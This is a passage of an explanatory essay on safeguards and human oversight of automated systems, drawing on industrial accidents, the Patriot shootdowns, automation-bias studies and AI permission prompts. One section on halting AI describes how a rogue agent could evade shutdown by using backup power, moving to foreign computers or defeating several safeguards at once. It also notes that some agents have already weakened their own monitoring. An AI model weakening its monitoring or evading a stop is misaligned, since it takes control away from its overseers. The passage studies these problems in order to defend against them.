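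Other services took much longer to recover. AWS's management software must keep renewing a lease on each physical server that AWS rents out. Many leases had expired during the outage, and when DynamoDB came back, the software had so many to renew that the renewals timed out before they finished, and it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which restored the leases by 5:28.

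Later that morning another automatic safeguard began to remove working equipment. It tested new servers before their network settings had fully arrived, took them out of service when they failed, and put them back when the next test succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the testing system, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole locations. At 9:36 engineers turned off the switching and brought the healthy equipment back into service. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

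AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw and add further protection. It had described this automation as crucial, so turning it off must have had drawbacks. But because AWS could still turn it off everywhere, it had delegated control rather than abdicated it. The loss of control was brief, though the engineers had to improvise for some hours.

Customers also couldn't open support cases that night. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking component if it failed to respond. This time the component responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A component that gives wrong answers can do more damage than one that stops responding, but people planning for failures usually have the second kind in mind.

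Facebook's DNS servers and AWS's health tests were both designed to remove individual faulty parts, and both removed far too much when many parts seemed faulty at once. If most of a system suddenly looks broken, the cause is most likely the test or something that all the parts share. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one of its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, can remove in such a case. Operators can set a similar limit on almost any automatic safeguard and have it alert a person when it reaches that limit.

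### Separate safety systems in industrial plants

Chemical plants and refineries usually have separate control and safety systems. The control system runs the process from minute to minute. The safety system shuts the process down only when a temperature, pressure or level passes a dangerous limit. Ideally, it has its own sensor, logic and valve, so it can act even if the control system has failed or is causing the danger.

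HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system. It lists things the two might share, including power supplies, wiring routes, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff, as well as electronics. It also recommends different technology for different protective systems, because two identical controllers may contain the same mistake.

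When the safety plan relies on a person to act, HSE counts that person as part of the safety system. It assumes that even in a well-designed system the operator will typically fail to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the failure rate might fall to one in 100.

The guidance distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting off power, from active protection, such as pumping in emergency cooling water. Active protection depends on electricity and water, so those supplies become part of the safety system. A valve held open by power and closed by a spring is safer in a power cut than one that needs power to close, unless closing it is itself dangerous, as it would be for a valve that supplies a reactor's cooling water.

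Plant owners have good reasons to combine process control and safety systems. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* says that combined systems need fewer kinds of spare part and fewer trained people, and are easier to simulate. But one software bug can affect both functions, and someone reprogramming the controls may change a safety setting by accident. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body concerned with safety standards, warns that independence is harder to demonstrate when both functions run in the same controller.

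How much separation is justified depends on the hazard. The US design criteria for nuclear power plants (reproduced by CustomsMobile) include a criterion on separating protection systems from control systems. But according to guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, most non-power facilities, such as research reactors, can pose an acceptably small risk without this separation.

### How Buncefield lost both of its safeguards

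Separate equipment gives little protection if nobody knows whether it works. The Buncefield oil depot in southern England had a gauge and an independent switch to stop its petrol tanks from overflowing, but neither worked on 11 December 2005. COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' report on the causes, describes the sequence of failures.

The gauge on one tank stuck at 3:05 a.m. while a pipeline was filling the tank. Three alarms should have warned the control room at successively higher levels, but all three relied on the stuck gauge. The independent switch, set above those levels, should have closed the pipeline's valves automatically, but it failed too. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor who installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so periodic tests could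 leave the switch disabled.

Petrol began to spill from the roof of the tank at 5:37, more than two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. People outside saw a cloud of vapour and raised the alarm. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

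The control room screen also showed a red emergency stop button. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. Their only ways to stop the pipeline were to phone another terminal, rely on the independent switch working, or have someone use a call point on a neighbouring company's site.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, so the staff had plenty of warning. They tolerated this partly because they had the switch. They relied on the gauge in turn when the switch was out of action, which was often. The same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, so poor work by that contractor could also disable both devices, even if they were wired separately.

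Buncefield's managers could have discovered the missing padlock by raising the switch to its trip point, watching whether the valves closed, and then checking that everything was ready to work again after the test. Testing only the switch would not have shown whether the valves would close.

### When the stop causes the failure

A stop mechanism can also do harm when it works as intended. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, has a kill switch that quickly disables faulty rules in its software. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used the switch to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). They followed their written procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on this type of rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but another piece of code then tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and produced an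 error. For about 25 minutes, the error affected websites that accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

The mistake spread quickly because the kill switch sent its instructions to the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare releases most software changes gradually so it can catch mistakes while they affect few customers. An emergency stop often can't wait for a gradual release, so the practical alternative is to test it in advance on every kind of thing it may have to stop, preferably on a small part of the network.

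Cloudflare had the same access problem as Facebook. Its engineers reach their systems through the company's own security products, so a failure of its network could lock them out. Only a handful of people could use the emergency route, and it gave them few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. Each backup route is another way in for an attacker, so Cloudflare will have to guard each one as carefully as the main route.

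### Where to halt an AI system

An AI model runs on chips in a data centre, connects to the outside world through a network, and acts through accounts that other companies may control. Someone could interrupt it at any of these points. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes levels of intervention from hardware up to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical means to stop the AI, who may be neither its developer nor its owner.

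Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. At the network level, someone can block one address or cut the connections between many. At the hardware level, they can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader actions are likely to stop more of the system, but they also disrupt more people who have nothing to do with it.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options in six escalating steps, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly. The first three columns below summarize these steps, and the last lists inferred side effects.

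| Step | Who can take it | Why it might fail | What else it could disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm deploying the AI | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Very little |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about | Other work using the same connection or account |
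| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on equipment the developer doesn't control | All customers of that model |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Everything else in the building |
| Force networks to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, shared data centres | One overlooked connection may be enough | Other customers on the same connections |
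| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad | Possibly other users of the same supply |

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its developer may only need to block an address or an account. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, CSET expects that stopping it may require several broader actions and more coordination. Whoever orders a stop has to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive action that will end it, who can carry out that action, and how to verify that it worked.

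An order can also have a much broader effect than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Lawmakers have since proposed requiring AI kill switches, but a law can't limit a stop to its intended targets unless someone has built a way to do so.

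Stopping an AI in one known place is fairly easy. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that locally "you literally unplug a cable", but called doing it on a global scale almost impossible. Cutting the power may not be enough even locally, because data centre owners buy generators to keep their machines running through power cuts. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. If an agent can move to other computers before anyone finds it and orders a shutdown, cutting the power is unlikely to work at all.

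Controls inside the hardware would avoid some of these problems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips as possible measures for data centres. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip could require a regular signal, perhaps every minute, and stop when none arrived. This is passive protection of the kind HSE describes, since cutting the chip off from its operator would stop it. In Perimeter, by contrast, a loss of contact helps to trigger a launch.

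The drawback is that the chips then depend on the sender. If one office sent the signal to every AI chip in a country, a network failure like Facebook's could stop all of them within a minute, including those in hospitals. Allowing the chips to run for an hour without a signal would prevent most such accidents, but would also give a rogue system an hour to act. Several independent senders might be a better compromise, provided an order to stop reached all of them.

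The earlier arithmetic assumed that 30% of failures are shared, which makes sense when a stop fails by accident, as in a power cut. An AI agent that resisted being stopped would look for whatever the stop depended on. Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to make several safeguards fail at once. The shared portion could then be close to 100%, however well each safeguard had handled ordinary faults. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Some AI agents have already weakened their own monitoring, so an operator needs at least one source of information that the agent can't alter.

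Most operators can build such a stop mechanism without special chips. Suppose an insurer's claims agent has a pause button in its own settings. The button is useful for everyday faults, but it relies on the agent's software and can fail with it. The insurer can add a second stop at its bank, which runs on different systems and can freeze the account used to pay claims when a named manager phones. If that account also pays wages and builders, though, the manager may hesitate to freeze it.

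A separate account for the agent would solve that problem. The insurer could put in the £100,000 it can afford to lose and have the bank refuse any payment beyond the balance. If the agent settles 288 claims a day at an average of £300, it will need £86,400, so one transfer each morning is enough. If something goes wrong, the payments stop when the money runs out, even if nobody has noticed the fault. A person has to make each transfer after looking at the previous day's payments, because refilling the account automatically would remove the limit.

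## Making human approval a real decision

The daily transfer limits the insurer's losses only if the person who makes it checks the previous day's payments. After three months without a problem, that person may just glance at the total and approve the transfer. A human would still approve every transfer and could refuse one, but the decision would no longer depend on whether the payments were right.

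An approval involves judgement if the reviewer refuses bad proposals more often than good ones. A reviewer who approves 97% of both only adds delay. This problem can't be detected from the approval log, because a careful reviewer who receives mostly good proposals will also approve nearly all of them. To exercise judgement, a reviewer needs evidence beyond the machine's conclusion, and the time and freedom to act on it.

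### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode Patriot holds fire until an operator authorises a shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

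The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, having had about a minute to decide.

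The crew's check gave them less independent evidence than it seemed to. Patriot's computer had already counted the missing reply as one of its reasons for calling the Tornado a missile. Its other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's flight path met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and never had an overall view of which aircraft were flying where.

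If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. It is less clear how long they could safely have waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds, while the British inquiry puts it at a minute. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had witness statements and studied this one event closely, though the two figures may be measured from different starting points.

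Commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher that became ready would fire at once, and one did. According to Hawley's reconstruction, the missile used its own seeker to search for the nonexistent target and found a US Navy F/A-18.

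The second look was a sensible idea that put a human decision between the computer and the launch. But the tactical director who made that decision did not know, or did not remember, what it would set off.

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get permission, so the restriction took Patriot out of the fight, in Hawley's view, though by luck no more missiles came.

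### Why the crews trusted the display

The crews had good reasons to trust what their screens showed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The board also described a largely automatic operating protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, and said heavy missile attacks would require such a design.

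But Iraq fired few missiles, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. If both shootings count as false identifications, that is one error for every 20,500 flights, which sounds excellent. The same error rate looks very different depending on how many real missiles there are:

| | Real missiles engaged | Friendly flights | Wrong engagements | Share of engagements that were wrong |
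|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| An imagined heavy attack | 900 | 41,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

A crew that always follows the display would be wrong about once in 450 engagements in the imagined war, but in the real war it was wrong about once in five or six. The machine was the same, but it was used in a different place. A crew can't work out in a minute how much to doubt the display, so someone has to tell them beforehand.

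The British inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this training neglected false alarms. The American board of inquiry, as Hawley quotes it, criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". In a briefing covered by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

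Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Little of this information reached the people who trained operators. The Army assumed operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could. Hawley had warned about this kind of over-reliance in a 1992 paper, and a member of the investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

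Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's assessment, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The inquiries recommended changes to equipment, procedures and training. The British recommendations included a transponder check with every aircraft after take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and closer coordination over who flies where. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. The Army added oversight to firing decisions and now teaches crews how to query the computer's classifications. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. In his experience, officials thought that little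 more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement for human control.

### Experiments on automation bias

Hawley blames the shootings partly on automation bias. Psychologists have studied this bias mostly by giving people a computer aid that is usually right, then making it err while the correct information is visible. They distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which people follow the aid's bad advice.

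In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had eighty students carry out a simple flight simulation, half with an automated aid and half with only their instruments. The students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the instruments never did. When the aid failed to mention a problem, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same problems without an aid. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

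Professionals make these errors too. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator saw a false engine fire warning that no other instrument supported. All of them shut down the engine. About two thirds later remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there, which suggests that a warning can change what people think they saw.

Radiologists in a more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

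| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the best group got fewer than half of these scans right. The table doesn't show how each group did without suggestions, and some of the scans may have been hard to read regardless.

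Adding a second person doesn't reliably prevent these errors. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews made about as many as people working alone. In another study the same year, students made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Following a good aid most of the time is sensible, and people who ignored it would often do worse. The students went wrong because they didn't use the better evidence in front of them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in a worse position, since almost everything they could see agreed with the computer. Loading the missing codes would have helped them much more than telling them to resist automation bias.

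People are worse at spotting things that are rare, even when they work without an aid. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for targets, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor of a reliable machine is nearly always in the second situation, because the machine's faults are rare.

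### Disputed accounts of AI target lists

The most serious allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving the bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

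The army rejected this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

Later reporting weakened the first part of the denial more than the second. The Guardian described a 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how machine learning had helped find previously unknown members of an armed group. He also said people made the decisions. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that the army had relaxed its requirements for human intelligence to corroborate Lavender's suggestions. Neither report included records of how long officers spent on each name, so the 20-second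 figure still depended on anonymous witnesses.

If the figures are right, the size of the list helps explain why the reviews were so short. One officer would need about 26 eight-hour days to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and about 770 days at ten minutes each. An army that wants names quickly has to add reviewers, shorten the list or shorten the review, and shortening the review is the easiest.

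A short final check doesn't prove that nobody exercised judgement. If another analyst had already spent a day on the case, 20 seconds might be enough to confirm that the file was complete. The army's reply implies that there was earlier work of this kind, while the officers' account implies that for many names there was none. A log of what each person examined, and how often anyone removed a name, would do much to settle which account is right.

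### The US directive on autonomous weapons

American policy on such questions is in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Its other main requirements are:

- Designers must make clear to trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform by itself.
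- Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and must receive feedback on the system's status.
- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input.
- The military services must certify that operators' training prepares them to exercise judgement.
- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and again before the armed forces receive them.

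The first item would have applied directly to the order about the launchers. But the senior review has an exception for human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, which nearly describes Patriot in automatic mode. The exception makes sense because people handle these attacks worst without automation, but the attacks also leave supervisors the least time to think.

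Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined in this context. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would add some detail. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, give supervisors adequate data, and record how they selected targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

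The directive is also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a weapon could be controllable in this sense even if its supervisor approved everything without thinking.

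*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a different gap. The directive describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and people usually take this to mean a drone or a missile. CSIS argues that the definition should also cover software that chooses targets and directs the weapons. Although CSIS wants the United States to build more of this software, the change would bring more scrutiny to a system like the one Abraham described, in which a person formally approves each attack but software has done most of the choosing.

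### "Meaningful human control"

Many campaigners and some governments prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013. It argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals to, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control.

The United States has resisted the term "meaningful human control". American officials argue that control over a weapon is different from judgement about using force. A commander who fires a homing missile at a warship can't steer it after launch, but may have thought carefully about whether to launch. A rule that demanded control at every moment might forbid that missile and still allow an operator to approve a thousand targets without thinking. The officials also object that "meaningful" is subjective, but their preferred word, "appropriate", is subjective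 too, and neither word specifies how much human involvement is enough.

Other armed forces have used a mix of these terms. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, one British policy document refers to "appropriate human oversight" and another to "meaningful human control", while NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care.

Some scholars have tried to define the phrase more precisely. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to know that an attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon they have been trained on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant facts in its environment and to the moral reasons that matter to the people who designed and deployed it, a condition they call tracking. Its actions must also be traceable to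 at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

The philosophical version helps with systems that act too fast for anyone to approve each step, because the responsible person can be a commander or a designer who had time to think. It is harder to apply as a test. For example, Patriot's classification criteria responded to speed and altitude, which were relevant, but still failed to distinguish a Tornado from a missile. Horowitz and Scharre's version is easier to check, and the F/A-18 shooting clearly fails it because the tactical director did not make an informed decision to fire.

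### Rules that put a person in charge in name only

Civilian governments also rely on human approval, often to make automated decisions about benefits, policing or bail more acceptable. Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to introduce an algorithm that it would otherwise have to defend on its merits.

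Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification before the agency could proceed. This could delay some useful systems, and a small town may not be able to afford an experiment. But Patriot's developers relied on operators for years to catch classification errors without checking whether the operators could do it, when a few days of testing with false tracks might have been enough to find out.

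Weak oversight also leaves human operators to take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" (2019), because the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The tactical director in the F/A-18 shooting came close to this. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for not aborting the missile after launch, because it found there had been enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the finding relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said in a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible".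 The inquiry into the Tornado shooting found that the crew that shot it down had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Some operators who take the blame could have intervened. The safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg could have braked but was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators had criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, so the legal outcome did not address the company's part in the crash.

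In the accountability experiments, students who had to answer for their decisions made fewer errors, but they had reliable instruments to check and knew beforehand that they would be held accountable. The experiments don't show that blaming operators helps when either condition is missing. Punishing an operator who had no reliable instruments to check mainly teaches the next one to refuse everything or to keep quiet about near misses.

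### Approving an AI agent's commands

Millions of people now face a smaller version of the Patriot crew's decision at work. An AI agent that writes software may ask permission before running each command, and one task can produce dozens of requests. Most commands are harmless, but some could delete a company's data. After many routine approvals, people pay less attention to each request, an effect called approval fatigue.

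Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test so far of whether people catch dangerous permission requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An outside research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

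Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the timing of the dangerous request was chosen, and people who click through 50 requests may be hastier than people who don't. The 17% may be more striking, because it means that even near the start, five out of six testers approved a command they should have refused. Tiredness therefore explains only part of the failure.

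Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The 97% alone is little evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The rejected plans show that the same users are willing to say no when a question is worth answering, though they may simply want the work done differently. Nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users would catch one.

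The testers had no data of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer with access to a live customer database would. They may also have assumed, correctly, that the study wouldn't let them do real damage. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and someone using a familiar tool on a deadline might do even worse. Anthropic was also about to stop asking for these approvals by default, so it had a commercial interest in showing that they didn't work. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers at work would catch a dangerous command, but it is much better evidence that a permission prompt can fail most of the time while looking like a safeguard.

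### Whether a better check can replace the reviewer

Anthropic drew the conclusion that an automated check should do most of this work. Its own check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. The company's published totals allow a fuller comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
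| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed, instead of six. So a person who clicks through every request would have added very little as a backup to the check.

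In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He also pointed out that it misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

An average detection rate counts every dangerous command equally, however much damage it would do. Suppose that out of 1,000 such commands, 990 would cost £100 each and ten would cost £1 million each. An automated check that stopped only the 990 cheap ones would have a detection rate of 99% but allow £10 million in losses. A human reviewer who caught a random 13.6% would allow about £8.7 million on average. These numbers are hypothetical, and Anthropic has some evidence against the worry that its automated check allows more harm than human approval. Among real sessions that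 its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Better detection strengthens an operator's position, but operators still need to be able to intervene. If a company's agents attempted 50 dangerous commands a year like those in the study, it would expect five or six to get past the check. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 99.7%. Someone would then have to stop the agent and repair the damage. People also need to intervene for reasons unrelated to danger. A manager may cancel a project halfway through, or notice that the agent is doing harmless work for the wrong customer.

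Whether handing approvals to an automated check amounts to abdication depends on how well the operator can still take them back. Anthropic lets administrators turn the automatic mode off, and users can still interrupt the agent, so an organisation that uses these powers has delegated the approvals and can reclaim them. An organisation that let the check approve everything and kept nobody who could follow the agent's work would find it much harder to resume human approval.

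Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given its own results, that advice will only work if those reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

### Designing an approval that someone might refuse

The simplest improvement is to ask for fewer, larger decisions. If one employee at the insurer has six hours a day to approve all 288 of the agent's claims, that leaves 75 seconds for each. Reviewing only the 12 most consequential claims would allow half an hour for each, and the £100,000 account limits the damage from the rest. Some of the 12 should be ordinary claims picked at random, so that the insurer can find problems among the smaller ones too.

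Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a way for programmers to avoid repeated approval requests, which users tune out. The agent can present its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before work begins, and the user can still interrupt later. The drawback is that one approval covers many actions. A sensible plan may contain one bad step, and an agent may find halfway through that the plan won't work. Approval should therefore lapse when the plan changes significantly, and a few actions, such as deleting records, may need separate approval even if they were in the plan.

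The order in which a reviewer sees information also affects the decision. If the insurer's screen opens with "Recommend: refuse", the employee will read the file looking for reasons to refuse. The screen could instead open with the photographs, the policy and the customer's letter, and display the agent's recommendation only after the employee enters a provisional answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one in which people made their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong AI advice more than adding an explanation did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an employer should expect complaints.

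Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, when they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Asking people to decide first is worthwhile if a wrong approval would be much worse than a wrong refusal, but not if the AI is usually right and delay is harmful.

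The person approving a decision needs at least some evidence from outside the system. A customer's original photographs can show that the agent is wrong, which the agent's own summary of them probably won't. For a Patriot crew, outside evidence would have come from a working link to headquarters and the published routes of returning aircraft. Displaying "missile, no reply to query" in larger letters would only have emphasized the computer's classification.

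A reviewer also needs time to refuse. A claim can wait until tomorrow, so it should go unpaid if the reviewer doesn't respond, but if a Patriot battery holds fire while its crew thinks, the people it protects may die. With missiles, people can more usefully decide in advance where and when to allow automatic fire, how broad the classification criteria should be, and which corridors friendly aircraft will use. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. A commander can take hours over these decisions and consult someone who disagrees.

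Refusing has to be about as easy as approving. If one click approves a payment but a refusal requires a written report and a call to the supplier, a tired employee will approve. The insurer could add a "hold until tomorrow" button that asks for no explanation, and leave holds out of the figures it uses to judge how quickly staff work. Some employees will overuse the button at first, which will delay payment to a few honest customers by a day.

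## Keeping people able to take over

When a reviewer refuses an AI agent's proposal, someone still has to do the task properly. If the insurer's agent misjudges a claim for a flooded house, a handler must work out what the policy covers and what the repairs should cost. A handler who has spent two years only approving and refusing proposals may have forgotten how. An operator can therefore lose the ability to take over while it still employs all its staff. The 40 plant workers in the earlier example could have lost their skills well before they retired.

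### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers often see people as unreliable and try to remove them, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to specify. People are left with the other tasks, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. A takeover usually means that something is wrong, so the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation has removed the everyday work that maintained that skill.

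Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, described three things that a person needs when taking over:

- **Physical skill.** An experienced worker changes a plant's output with a few well-timed actions. A beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Someone who hasn't touched the controls for years may behave like a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling.
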